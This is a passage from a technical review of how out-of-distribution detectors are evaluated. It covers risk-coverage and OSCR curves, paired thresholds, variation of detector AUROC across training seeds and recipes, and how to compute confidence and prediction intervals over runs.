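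The materials benchmark *MOOD* shows how far this measure can differ from AUROC. Its models predict numbers, such as a crystal's refractive index, so risk means the average size of the prediction error. All 15 of its detectors distinguished ID from OOD materials about as well as chance, with average AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. But refusing the inputs with the highest scores removed large errors more often than refusing inputs at random. For the eight detectors with risk–coverage results, average SPE ranged from 0.14 to 0.37.

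Isolation forest is the clearest case in *MOOD* of AUROC and SPE disagreeing. Its average AUROC of 0.502 is no better than chance, but its average SPE of 0.35 means it closes about a third of the gap between random refusal and perfect refusal. That supports judging detectors on the errors they prevent, but only modestly, because a detector that leaves two-thirds of the gap open still lets most of the unreliable predictions through. The risk–coverage results also come from only one training run in each of 257 settings.

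*MOOD* also gives a practical reason to normalise. The detectors' average AURCs lie between 6.6 and 8.1, but their medians are between 0.08 and 0.10. Typical errors are in the tens for the frequency of lattice vibrations and below 0.2 for several other properties, so the vibration frequency dominates the averages. Isolation forest has the lowest average AURC of the eight detectors but not the lowest median.

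Like AUROC, AURC has the weakness of averaging over operating points that nobody would use. A factory that has to grade at least 95% of its potatoes gains nothing from low risk at 20% coverage, so it should read the risk off the risk-coverage curve at 95% coverage.

### Curves that include outliers

Risk–coverage curves originally described ID inputs alone. Li and colleagues add outliers by counting each accepted outlier as an error:

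$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted ID inputs with wrong answers} + \text{accepted outliers}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}.$$

The risk is one minus the accuracy on all accepted inputs, and coverage is the share of ID inputs accepted. In the example, the risk is 18.2% at full coverage, 11.1% at 95% and 6.1% at 80%. The curve of risk against coverage, like the accuracy, depends on the share of outliers in the test set.

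The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve avoids that dependence. Its vertical axis is the share of all ID inputs that the system answers correctly, and its horizontal axis is the share of outliers that it accepts. In the example, the curve's right-hand end is the classifier with no detector, which accepts all outliers and answers 90.0% of ID inputs correctly. Moving left, the share of correct answers is 89.8% with 65% of outliers accepted, 88.0% with 40% accepted and 76.5% with 15% accepted. The curve cannot rise above the classifier's accuracy, so its drop below that level shows how many correct answers are lost as the system accepts fewer outliers.

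The area under an OSCR curve has a simple meaning. It is the probability that the classifier gets a random ID input right and that this input also looks less suspicious than a random outlier. That makes it the product of two familiar numbers:

$$\text{area under OSCR} = a\cdot\text{AUROC}_\text{correct}.$$

With 77% accuracy and the AUROCs that Krumpl and colleagues report for correctly classified images, the area is 69.9% for MSP, 69.0% for GRAM and 68.6% for KNN. MSP is slightly ahead here, although it ranks last by ordinary AUROC.

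The reversal comes from how each measure treats the classifier's mistakes. AUROC penalises a detector for scoring a misclassified ID input as more suspicious than an outlier. OSCR ignores misclassified inputs because they cannot count as correct at any threshold. The risk–coverage curve rewards a detector for refusing them. Choosing among these measures therefore also means deciding whether a detector should get credit for flagging the classifier's mistakes, and that decision can change which detector ranks first.

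The area under OSCR also rises with accuracy, so a better classifier can make up for a worse detector. This is reasonable when comparing whole systems, and it doesn't affect comparisons between detectors on one classifier, since the accuracy $a$ is the same for all of them.

### One threshold or two

If a system should refuse both outliers and likely mistakes, a single score has to identify both. The ideal score for outliers is the likelihood ratio between OOD and ID inputs, but Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ideal score for likely mistakes is the expected error on the input.

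When both kinds of failure count, the best rule is to accept the inputs that are most likely to get a correct answer. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the classifier is wrong about $x$ if $x$ is ID, $L(x)$ the likelihood ratio, and $r$ the number of outliers per ID input as before. The chance of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1-q(x)}{1+r\,L(x)}.$$

A score that suits a benchmark with many outliers may be a poor choice for a system that rarely receives one. For example, one input might look ordinary but have low classifier confidence ($q = 0.3$, $L = 1$), while another looks strange but has high confidence ($q = 0.02$, $L = 5$). With one outlier for every ten ID inputs, their chances of being ID and correctly classified are 64% and 65%, so it matters little which the system refuses first. With one outlier per thousand, the chances are 70% and 98%, and the system should clearly refuse the first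 input before the second.

Averly and Chao found that MSP was the best of five detectors at catching ID mistakes on all six networks they tested, but no single detector was best for new classes. They suggested combining MSP with another detector. Li and colleagues tested such combinations by accepting an input only if it passes two thresholds, one on MSP and one on a separate OOD score. These are their results for a CIFAR-100 classifier with 77.3% accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The figures are AURCs with accepted outliers counted as errors, so lower is better.

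| Detector | Alone, near outliers | Alone, far outliers | With MSP, near outliers | With MSP, far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.203 | 0.368 | | |
| Energy | 0.206 | 0.346 | 0.198 | 0.342 |
| Maximum logit | 0.204 | 0.346 | 0.198 | 0.343 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.202 | 0.355 |
| KNN | 0.221 | 0.347 | 0.197 | 0.335 |
| GRAM | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.201 | 0.313 |

Used alone, MSP was the best of these six detectors on near outliers, and GRAM was by far the worst on both kinds. But on far outliers, combining MSP with GRAM worked better than combining it with any of the others, cutting the AURC from 0.368 to 0.313. This is probably because GRAM's score contains information that the classifier's confidence lacks, while energy and maximum logit largely repeat what MSP already measures. On near outliers, adding a second detector to MSP didn't help much.

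A second threshold can also ease the dispute over false alarms, because it shows why the system refused an input. The food-sorting line could discard items that fail the OOD threshold and send those that fail only the MSP threshold to a person for grading.

The comparison favours the pairs, however, because for each level of coverage, Li and colleagues take the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. One of those pairs is equivalent to using MSP alone, so adding a second score cannot make the result worse, even if that score is pure noise. The small gains on near outliers are therefore weak evidence that a second score helps.

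Li and colleagues ran a stricter check, using their F1 and a detector called ReAct, which clips unusually large activations inside the network. They chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, then tested them on handwritten digits. MSP and ReAct together had an F1 of 26.0%, against 24.4% for MSP alone and 24.9% for ReAct alone. With thresholds chosen on the digits, the figures were 31.9%, 27.2% and 30.3%. With the CIFAR-10 thresholds, the pair still scored about one point higher than the better single detector, but nearly six points lower than it did with thresholds chosen on the digits.

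## How much results change when the model is trained again

The thresholds, curves and intervals described so far each apply to one trained network. If a developer trains the same model again with a new random seed, the classifier will usually be about as accurate as before, but a detector built on it may be much better or worse. Published standard deviations of AUROC across runs range from less than 0.1 to about 15 points.

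### Ten seeds and seven detectors

The highest figure comes from Szyc and colleagues. They trained a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 and a smaller MobileNet classifier on CIFAR-100 ten times each, changing only the seed. They ran seven post-hoc detectors on every network: MSP, maximum logit, energy, KNN, Mahalanobis and two versions of the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF flags an input if the training data around it are sparser than around its neighbours. One version uses Euclidean distance and the other uses the angle between feature vectors (cosine distance).

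The ResNets averaged 92.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. These are their AUROCs in per cent, as mean ± standard deviation over the ten runs. "Spread" is the best run minus the worst, and "rank" is the range of places each detector took among the seven.

| Detector | SVHN | Spread | Rank | CIFAR-100 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 3.3 | 1–3 | 85.9 ± 0.4 | 1.3 |
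| Maximum logit | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 4.8 | 1–5 | 87.7 ± 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Energy | 84.3 ± 1.5 | 4.8 | 2–6 | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 ± 6.3 | 23.0 | 4–7 | 63.9 ± 6.8 | 21.5 |
| KNN | 76.8 ± 14.9 | 50.0 | 1–7 | 64.3 ± 7.7 | 24.1 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 83.0 ± 7.0 | 27.8 | 1–4 | 60.2 ± 3.8 | 13.1 |
| LOF, cosine | 70.8 ± 6.3 | 22.4 | 6–7 | 57.8 ± 3.4 | 9.1 |

When house numbers were the outliers, KNN was the best of the seven detectors with one seed and the worst with another, so a researcher who trained only one network could honestly have reported either result.

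The three scores that use only the classifier's outputs were far more stable on these ResNets. The difference was less clear on the MobileNets. With house numbers as the outliers, the output-based scores had spreads of 15 to 18 points, and the feature-based ones had spreads of 10 to 23.

A spread of 50 points is probably not typical even for KNN. KNN averaged only 64% against CIFAR-100 on these ResNets, compared with 90.6% in OpenOOD v1.5 on near outliers, which include CIFAR-100. These networks' features were therefore unusually poor for detection, and a training recipe that produces poor features may also produce features that vary more between runs.

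### Other changes that hardly affect accuracy

Szyc and colleagues varied several other details that papers often leave out.

**Data split.** They pooled the original training and test images, split them at random ten times and trained a network on each split. KNN's standard deviation on house numbers was 3.1 points, much lower than with different seeds. The ResNets were also more accurate, at 94.4%, so something besides the split probably differed between the two experiments. The MobileNets showed the opposite of the usual pattern. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the standard deviations were about 7 to 8 points for the three output-based scores and 1.5 for KNN.

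**Stopping epoch.** Late in training, accuracy was almost flat, but the AUROC on house numbers rose and fell enough from one epoch to the next to change which detector ranked first. The AUROC was steadier when the outliers came from the other CIFAR dataset. A good epoch in one run may not be good in later runs. Lu and Yan found that for two of their graph detectors, the best epoch under one seed scored lower than the last epoch under another seed.

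Several public implementations of ResNet adapt the network to small images in different ways. Szyc and colleagues trained three of them, with accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%. The AUROC of the maximum-logit score on house numbers was 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1%. They trained each version only once, but the seed is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap, because ten seeds of one version gave a spread of 4.8 points.

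MixUp is an augmentation method that blends pairs of training images and their labels. On a ResNet trained with MixUp, MSP had an AUROC of 88.6% on house numbers, but energy had only 29.1%, far below chance. With random cropping and padding instead, energy reached 93.5%. MixUp also lowered classification accuracy to 89.4%.

Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, eight times to sort news articles into world, sports and business, and used science and technology articles as the outliers. Classification accuracy was 97.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. MSP was the least stable detector, scoring 71.1 ± 11.8 with a spread of 36 points. KNN scored 79.2 ± 5.2 and Mahalanobis scored 78.1 ± 2.6.

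### Why the detector changes when accuracy does not

Szyc and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of learning where the data of each class lie, which a feature-based detector relies on. The CIFAR-10 ResNets had only 5,000 training images per class to cover a feature space of about 2,000 dimensions. A classifier needs only the boundaries between classes, which are much easier to learn, and retraining produces boundaries that work about equally well.

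The last layer of the network shows how features can change without affecting the classifier. It computes the logits from the features $z$ as

$$f = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ has one row per class. With 10 classes and 2,048 features, there are at least 2,038 independent directions in which $z$ can move without changing any logit. Two training runs can therefore give an outlier the same logits but place it close to the training data in one network and far away in the other. MSP, energy and maximum logit would not change at all, but KNN and Mahalanobis distances could change a lot.

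This explains the ResNet results but not the unstable MSP scores on text. Training fits the logits of ID inputs, but the logits of outliers depend largely on chance. For example, suppose a simple classifier computes its logits as weighted sums of the pixels, and the last pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. Training never changes the weights on that pixel, so they keep their random starting values. A new seed changes those weights without affecting the logits of any ID image. But if an outlier has a value of 10 at that pixel, its logits change by ten times as much as the weights do.

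Jordan cites a theory of this kind by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who studied logistic regression, and reports that results from ImageNet classifiers agree with it. The theory predicts that runs will differ most on inputs unlike anything in the training data. It also suggests that pretraining should reduce these differences, because every run then starts from the same weights.

### Newer studies with smaller variation

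Some studies from 2026 found much smaller differences between runs. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with five seeds. The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance from two layers of features. A small network, trained with images of house numbers and random noise as example outliers, then combines that distance with two other signals. The AUROC averaged over three kinds of outlier was 0.9337, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, or about 0.9 points. A detector that relies on features can therefore be fairly stable, at least when its last stage learns from examples of outliers.

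A standard deviation of 0.9 points is still large compared with the improvements papers report. Ray's main finding is that leaving out CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class together, raises the average AUROC by 1.17 points. This compares one run of each version, both with the same seed, and Ray did not retrain the version without CenterLoss with other seeds. The five runs with CenterLoss ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%. If both versions vary this much and independently, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points even if the versions were equally good.

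Using the same seed for both versions does little to remove this noise. When Jordan kept the seed but changed a single starting weight by 0.1%, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Adding a term to the loss changes training far more than changing one weight so slightly.

Repeating an evaluation with new seeds does not always measure the effect of retraining. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proposes a detector based on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The detector needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model. To score an image, it adds random noise, then shifts the noisy image slightly in random directions to see how the model responds. Changing only the detector's seeds would show the effect of those random draws, not how much the results would change if the diffusion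 model were retrained.

Paplhám and colleagues found that the ranking of their uncertainty methods was stable across seeds. Each method's AUROC could still have a large standard deviation, because all the AUROCs can move together if some runs are better for every method.

### What separates stable results from unstable ones

In almost every study, how much results change between runs depends on the kind of outlier. The table gives standard deviations between runs, in percentage points. All are for AUROC except the last row, which is for classification accuracy on images from the known classes.

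| Measurement | Closer to the training data | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| KNN, CIFAR-10 ResNets of Szyc and colleagues | CIFAR-100: 7.7 | SVHN: 14.9 |
| MSP, same networks | CIFAR-100: 0.4 | SVHN: 1.1 |
| Ray's detector | CIFAR-100: 0.4 | SVHN: 1.3, noise: 2.1 |
| Accuracy, Jordan's ImageNet classifiers | New photographs: 0.07 | Sketches: 0.26 |

Ray's detector varied more on house numbers and noise than on CIFAR-100, even though it had trained on examples of the first two but not of CIFAR-100. In the ten-seed experiments of Szyc and colleagues, all seven detectors on MobileNets and six of the seven on ResNets had a larger standard deviation on house numbers than on the other CIFAR dataset. The exception was Mahalanobis on ResNets, with 6.3 points on house numbers and 6.8 on CIFAR-100. In their experiment with random data splits, however, all the feature-based detectors on ResNets varied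 more on CIFAR-100 than on house numbers.

Language models show a similar pattern. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is wrong. Over five seeds, the probes' scores varied more when the test data differed more from the training data. One probe trained on a different task from the test had a standard deviation of 0.10 on a single dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Averaging its score over three datasets reduced this to 0.05.

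That reduction is about what one would expect if the random variation between training runs is independent across datasets. A benchmark average can therefore have a small standard deviation even when the standard deviation is large for the type of outlier a particular user cares about.

The distinction between output-based and feature-based scores is a less reliable guide to stability. Output-based scores were more stable than feature-based scores on the CIFAR-10 ResNets, but not on text or on the MobileNets with random splits. MSP may therefore not be stable on a new model, even though it was stable on a CIFAR-10 ResNet.

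The evidence on pretraining is also mixed. In the text experiment, every run started from the same BERT weights, and the Mahalanobis detector was fairly stable. Each run added a new last layer, which may be why MSP varied so much. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. After removing the noise due to the finite test set, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Pretraining therefore does not guarantee stable runs, and none of these studies retrained the same detector with and without pretraining.

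### Reducing the variation

Normalising the features during training can make detection more consistent. The method divides each feature vector by its length before the last layer, so a longer vector cannot raise the network's confidence. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that this substantially improved the worst results among randomly initialised networks.

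Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, trained a network with normalised feature vectors, then turned the normalisation off and treated inputs with short vectors as outliers. This would work poorly on an ordinary network because standard training pushes all feature vectors towards the same length. With normalisation, the length no longer affects the training loss, and each update pushes the vector at a right angle to its direction, which makes it slightly longer. Familiar patterns that receive many such updates end up with long vectors.

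Fifteen normalised ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, had an average AUROC of 97.4% on images of house numbers, with a range of 96.3% to 98.6%. Networks without normalisation averaged 77.8% with the same length-based score, far below even the worst normalised run. Normalisation lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Even the worst runs scored well, but these results don't show how much of the narrow range is due to normalisation. The 2023 paper gives no range for ordinary networks, and feature length is a poor score for them anyway. An average AUROC of 97% also limits the range, because no run can score above 100%.

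Averaging a network's weights over the course of training may also make results vary less between runs. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar objects on roads. At every training step, the method keeps 99.5% of the old average and adds 0.5% of the current weights. After one epoch, the detector's average precision on one test set was 49.3 ± 0.7 with averaging and 46.4 ± 1.9 without it (mean ± standard deviation over three seeds). Standard deviations from three seeds are very rough, but averaging gave the smaller one in all nine comparisons, which covered three test sets at three epochs. The comparisons reuse the same few runs, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments.

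### Operating points can vary more than AUROC

The normalised networks look less consistent when measured at a single operating point. Across the 15 runs, AUROC on house numbers varied by 2.3 points, but FPR95 ranged from 6.9% to 23.5%. FPR95 here is probably the miss rate at 5% false alarms, because Haas and colleagues use a score that is higher for ID images. If so, a developer who trained the network once might get a detector that misses anywhere from about one house number in 14 to one in 4.

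Szyc and colleagues report a similar figure in their supplement, the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate. They do not say which class is positive, but the figure describes one point on the ROC curve either way. On the CIFAR-10 ResNets with house numbers as the outliers, this rate had a larger standard deviation than AUROC for all seven detectors. For MSP, the standard deviation was 2.2 points for this rate and 1.1 for AUROC. The corresponding values were 12.2 and 7.0 for Euclidean LOF, and 19.2 and 14.9 for KNN. KNN's mean rate was only 19.3%, about the same as its standard deviation.

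The variation was extreme for the MobileNets with random data splits when they were tested on CIFAR-10. The maximum-logit score's AUROC had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, while its true negative rate was 34.3% with a standard deviation of 23.1 points.

Results at a fixed operating point can vary less than AUROC. On text, the standard deviation was 11.8 points for MSP's AUROC but 2.1 points for its true negative rate, which averaged 16.9%. A useless detector would get 5%, so rates near that level have little room to fall. A small standard deviation can therefore mean that a detector is consistently bad at the operating point rather than dependable.

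All these figures were calculated with a new threshold for each network. Results can vary even more if a developer keeps the old threshold after retraining. *TRACE* (2026), which detects harmful text written by language models, used a threshold of 0.5 with three seeds. Its figures are for two sets of responses from the same language model.

| Test data | AUROC | False-alarm rate at the fixed threshold |
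|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.9753 ± 0.0009 | 0.0354 ± 0.0127 |
| S-Eval | 0.9837 ± 0.0008 | 0.0607 ± 0.0279 |

On WildGuard, the AUROC was almost the same in every run, but the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate was more than a third of its mean. One standard deviation either side of the mean spans 2.3% to 4.8%, or 23,000 to 48,000 false alarms per million harmless texts. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It may also understate the variation from a full retraining, because *TRACE* changed only the final detector and reused one trained representation of the text.

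### Why score scales shift between runs

A fixed threshold can fail after retraining because the scores change, even if their order and therefore the AUROC stay almost the same.

Adding 1 to every logit lowers every energy and maximum-logit score by 1 without changing the softmax probabilities or the training loss. Two networks that differ only in this way have the same ROC curve, but a threshold chosen on one network gives the wrong false-alarm rate on the other.

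Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change MSP, but multiplying the logits does. Doubling every logit, for example, leaves the predicted classes unchanged but makes the classifier more confident in each one. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) therefore compares training runs by the gap between logits rather than by their decisions alone. Two networks can be equally accurate and still have very different distributions of this gap.

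Even a small shift in ID scores matters at a low false-alarm rate, as with drift after calibration. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of less than 0.2 standard deviations would be enough to explain the typical variation of *TRACE* on WildGuard.

Someone who retrains a model should set the threshold again, using the new network's scores on the calibration set. This keeps the false-alarm rate close to its target, apart from sampling error. The detection rate can still vary, because retraining can change the ROC curve.

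### Separating the seed from the recipe

The seed is only one reason two networks with the same architecture can differ. Krumpl and colleagues chose 56 ResNet-50 classifiers to cover different training recipes, including various kinds of augmentation, longer training schedules and adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network misclassify them. They ran 21 detectors on each network, with eight OOD datasets in four categories: near, far, extreme and synthetic.

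They then used an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in AUROC among its possible sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22% |
| Pairing of model and detector | 21.05% |
| Combination of model, detector and OOD category | 8.66% |
| Residual | 10.62% |
| Everything else | 25.45% |

The pairing term measures how much particular detectors suit particular networks. It excludes differences that arise because some networks are better for all detectors or some detectors are better on all networks. Its share was 21%, far larger than that of the network alone or the detector alone. The share rose to 33.4% when Krumpl and colleagues left out near outliers, on which most detectors struggle.

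This is good evidence that a ranking of detectors on one network may not hold on another, but it doesn't show that the recipe is responsible. Each recipe had only one network, so the effect of the recipe and the effect of the seed are mixed together. If $\sigma^2_\text{recipe}$ is the variance between recipes and $\sigma^2_\text{seed}$ the variance between runs of one recipe, the variance between recipe averages is

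$$\sigma^2_\text{recipe} + \frac{\sigma^2_\text{seed}}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of runs per recipe. With $k=1$ there is no way to tell the two parts apart. Even 56 runs of a single recipe could produce a pairing term, because a new seed can change KNN's AUROC by many points and MSP's by very few.

Some differences between recipes are too large to be due to the seed alone. In the experiments of Szyc and colleagues, switching from cropping and padding to MixUp lowered energy's AUROC by 64 points, while its standard deviation across seeds was 1.5. Krumpl and colleagues found a plausible mechanism. Strong regularisation such as MixUp compresses the feature space and narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more.

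Krumpl and colleagues recommend KNN and GRAM for networks with unusual training recipes because these detectors varied less from recipe to recipe than many others. In the other study's CIFAR-10 experiment, however, KNN was the least stable detector across seeds.

The number of classes may explain part of the disagreement. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so its last layer can use up to 1,000 directions in a 2,048-dimensional feature space, while a CIFAR-10 classifier's can use only 10. Training on ImageNet therefore controls much more of the space in which KNN measures distance. These studies did not test this explanation directly, and the poor features of the CIFAR-10 ResNets may also contribute.

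A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work for detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, which classified 76.2% of images correctly. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). A team that adopts a newer training recipe for a small gain in accuracy should therefore test its detector again.

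### Is the variation between runs harmless?

In a paper first titled *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan argues that most of the variation in ordinary accuracy between training runs is harmless because it comes from the particular test images.

Jordan divided the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves and evaluated 60,000 networks on both. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second. Training many networks and keeping the most accurate one would therefore have hardly improved accuracy on new images.

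Each network makes a slightly different set of mistakes, and whether it gets one difficult image wrong says almost nothing about whether it gets another wrong. The number of mistakes then varies like the number of heads in a series of tosses of biased coins. For a classifier with two classes and an error rate $\varepsilon$, Jordan shows that the variance of test accuracy between runs is approximately

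$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of test images. With 5% errors and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 points even if all the networks are equally good.

The formula relies on class-wise calibration, which means that if 30% to 40% of the networks call each image in some group a cat, then 30% to 40% of those images are cats. This property has no obvious equivalent for outliers. None of a classifier's labels is correct for an image of a house number, so calibration doesn't link the share of networks that accept the image to any correct label.

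The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a rough estimate of how much AUROC varies with the choice of test sample. For 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD inputs, the standard error is about 0.3 points in each of the cases below. This probably overestimates how much the test sample contributes to differences between runs, because all the networks are tested on the same images and a difficult sample lowers all their scores together.

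| Detector and outliers | Standard deviation between runs | Share of variance that sampling could explain |
|---|---|---|
| KNN, SVHN | 14.9 | less than 0.1% |
| MSP, SVHN | 1.1 | about 6% |
| MSP, CIFAR-100 | 0.4 | about 40% |

Jordan's argument therefore applies only in part. When outliers are close to the training data and the detector uses the classifier's outputs, a good share of the variation may be due to chance in which test images were chosen. For KNN on house numbers, almost all of the variation comes from real differences between networks, which more test images would not remove. The mistakes cannot be independent here, because 10,000 independent outcomes would average out. A network that misclassifies one house number as familiar tends to misclassify many others.

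Jordan also found that accuracy on unfamiliar images varied more from one training run to the next. The estimated standard deviation was 0.18 points on each of the two shifted test sets besides sketches, one of artistic renditions and the other of household objects in unusual positions. That is about five times the figure for ordinary ImageNet images, and Jordan describes it as an exception to the paper's main conclusion.

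If the differences between networks are real, it can be worthwhile to train several and keep the best detector, although it would not be worthwhile to select for accuracy this way. Choosing the best detector requires outliers like those expected in use, and the benefit may not extend to other kinds. Among 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, Jordan found almost no relation between a network's accuracy on one unusual test set and its accuracy on another. The exception was a weak correlation between accuracy on artistic renditions and accuracy on sketches, two test sets that contain many similar images.

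## Computing intervals over training runs and comparing detectors

A claim about a method, unlike a claim about one trained network, requires several training runs. The broader the claim, the more factors must vary between runs.

| Claim | What to repeat | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| This network catches 60% of outliers at 1% false alarms | nothing | test inputs |
| Networks trained this way on this dataset catch 60% on average | training, detector fitting, threshold calibration | training runs and test inputs |
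| This method works on data of this kind | the same, plus the data split and the tuning | data splits, training runs and test inputs |

### What to change from run to run

Most researchers who repeat an experiment change only the seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Bouthillier and colleagues, measures how much variation this leaves out. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each, on five tasks from image recognition, language and biology. Drawing new training and test data from the same pool caused the most variance. New initial weights and a new data order each generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the search for settings such as the learning rate caused about as much variance as new initial weights.

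Those results are for ordinary performance scores, and the sources of variation can rank differently for detectors. For KNN on house numbers, Szyc and colleagues found much more variation between seeds than between data splits.

Keeping a choice fixed in every run also limits what more runs can achieve. If the fixed choice happens to be lucky, it helps all the runs together, so their results are correlated. With $R$ runs, a variance of $\sigma^2$ for each and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of their mean is

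$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\big(1+(R-1)\rho\big),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand runs are worth no more than two independent ones.

This limit was severe in the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues. When only the initial weights changed, 100 runs gave no more information than about two fully independent repetitions. Varying everything except the tuning took no more computing time and gave as much information as 2 to 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. Repeating the tuning as well would have taken 1,070 hours instead of 21.

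Post-hoc detectors avoid most of that work. Choosing the number of neighbours in KNN requires no retraining, so an evaluator can easily repeat this choice for each network. The evaluator also has to set the threshold from each network's own calibration scores, because the scale of the scores varies between runs.

Some detectors have random parts of their own. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, propose one that compares a small trained network with an untrained copy of itself. On the image benchmarks with three trained classifiers, they ran the detector with five seeds for each classifier. The seed affected the results less than the choice of classifier did. Such an experiment gives 15 results but only three training runs, so one should average the five results for each classifier and compute the interval from the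 three averages.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation $s$ describes how much single runs differ from one another. The standard error, $s/\sqrt{R}$, describes how far the mean of $R$ runs is likely to be from the recipe's true mean. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the observed mean, computed so that 95% of such ranges contain the true mean. If the results $A_1, \dots, A_R$ are independent and roughly normal, with mean $\bar A$, the interval is

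$$\bar A \pm t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(A_r-\bar A)^2}.$$

The multiplier $t_{R-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. It is larger than the normal distribution's 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The last column below gives a 95% range for the true standard deviation.

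| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 $s$ | 0.45 to 32 times $s$ |
| 3 | 2.48 $s$ | 0.52 to 6.3 times $s$ |
| 5 | 1.24 $s$ | 0.60 to 2.9 times $s$ |
| 10 | 0.72 $s$ | 0.69 to 1.8 times $s$ |
| 20 | 0.47 $s$ | 0.76 to 1.5 times $s$ |

Going from two runs to three shrinks the interval by a factor of more than three, and going from three to five halves it. Further runs narrow it more slowly. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, it takes about 18 runs to get an interval of half a point either side of the mean.

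The five runs reported by Ray had a mean AUROC of 0.9337 and a standard deviation of 0.0085. The standard error is 0.0038, and multiplying it by 2.776, the multiplier for five runs, gives an interval of 0.9337 ± 0.0106, or about 0.923 to 0.944.

NumPy's standard deviation function divides by $R$ unless the user asks for $R-1$. Dividing by $R$ makes the standard deviation, and therefore the width of the interval, 11% too small with five runs and 18% too small with three.

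Papers often print a mean with "±" and a standard deviation, which readers can easily mistake for a confidence interval. OpenOOD v1.5 uses this format for its three-run results. Here are some of the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 and near outliers, in per cent, with the intervals they imply:

| Detector | Mean ± standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 90.1 to 91.1 |
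| MSP | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 87.4 to 88.7 |
| Energy | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 86.4 to 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 ± 2.4 | 78.2 to 90.2 |
| GRAM | 58.7 ± 4.8 | 46.7 to 70.7 |

Three runs are enough to show that KNN outperforms MSP on these test sets, but too few to tell whether the Mahalanobis detector is slightly better than MSP or ten points worse.

### The next run and the worst run

A developer about to retrain cares less about the mean of many runs than about the one network that will come out. A prediction interval for a single new run is

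$$\bar A \pm t_{R-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{R}}.$$

For Ray's detector, the prediction interval is 0.908 to 0.960, more than twice as wide as the confidence interval. More runs can make the confidence interval arbitrarily narrow, but they cannot make the prediction interval much narrower than two standard deviations either side of the mean.

Both formulas assume roughly normal results, which is a poor assumption when a few runs fail badly or the scores are close to 100%. For KNN on house numbers, the ten runs of Szyc and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 76.8% and a standard deviation of 14.9 points. This gives a prediction interval from 41% to 112%, although an AUROC can't exceed 100%. Computing the interval for $\log\frac{A}{1-A}$ and converting it back removes the impossible values, but adds no information about rare failures.

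Evaluators should therefore show every run, as a row of dots or a list, and identify the worst. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a new run is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of $R+1$ runs, so the chance that it is worse than all $R$ earlier ones is $1/(R+1)$, or 17% after five runs and 9% after ten.

A summary over seeds can also mislead if it reports only the worst run. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) compares models that predict how objects move, with rotational symmetry built in, against a baseline without it. In the hardest setting, the baseline's error on unfamiliar positions and orientations grew by a median factor of 24.8 over five seeds, and by a factor of 157 in the worst run. The abstract gives both figures, but the list of contributions gives only the 157. A reader of only that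 list would think the baseline's error typically grew about six times more than it did.

### Averaging ROC curves

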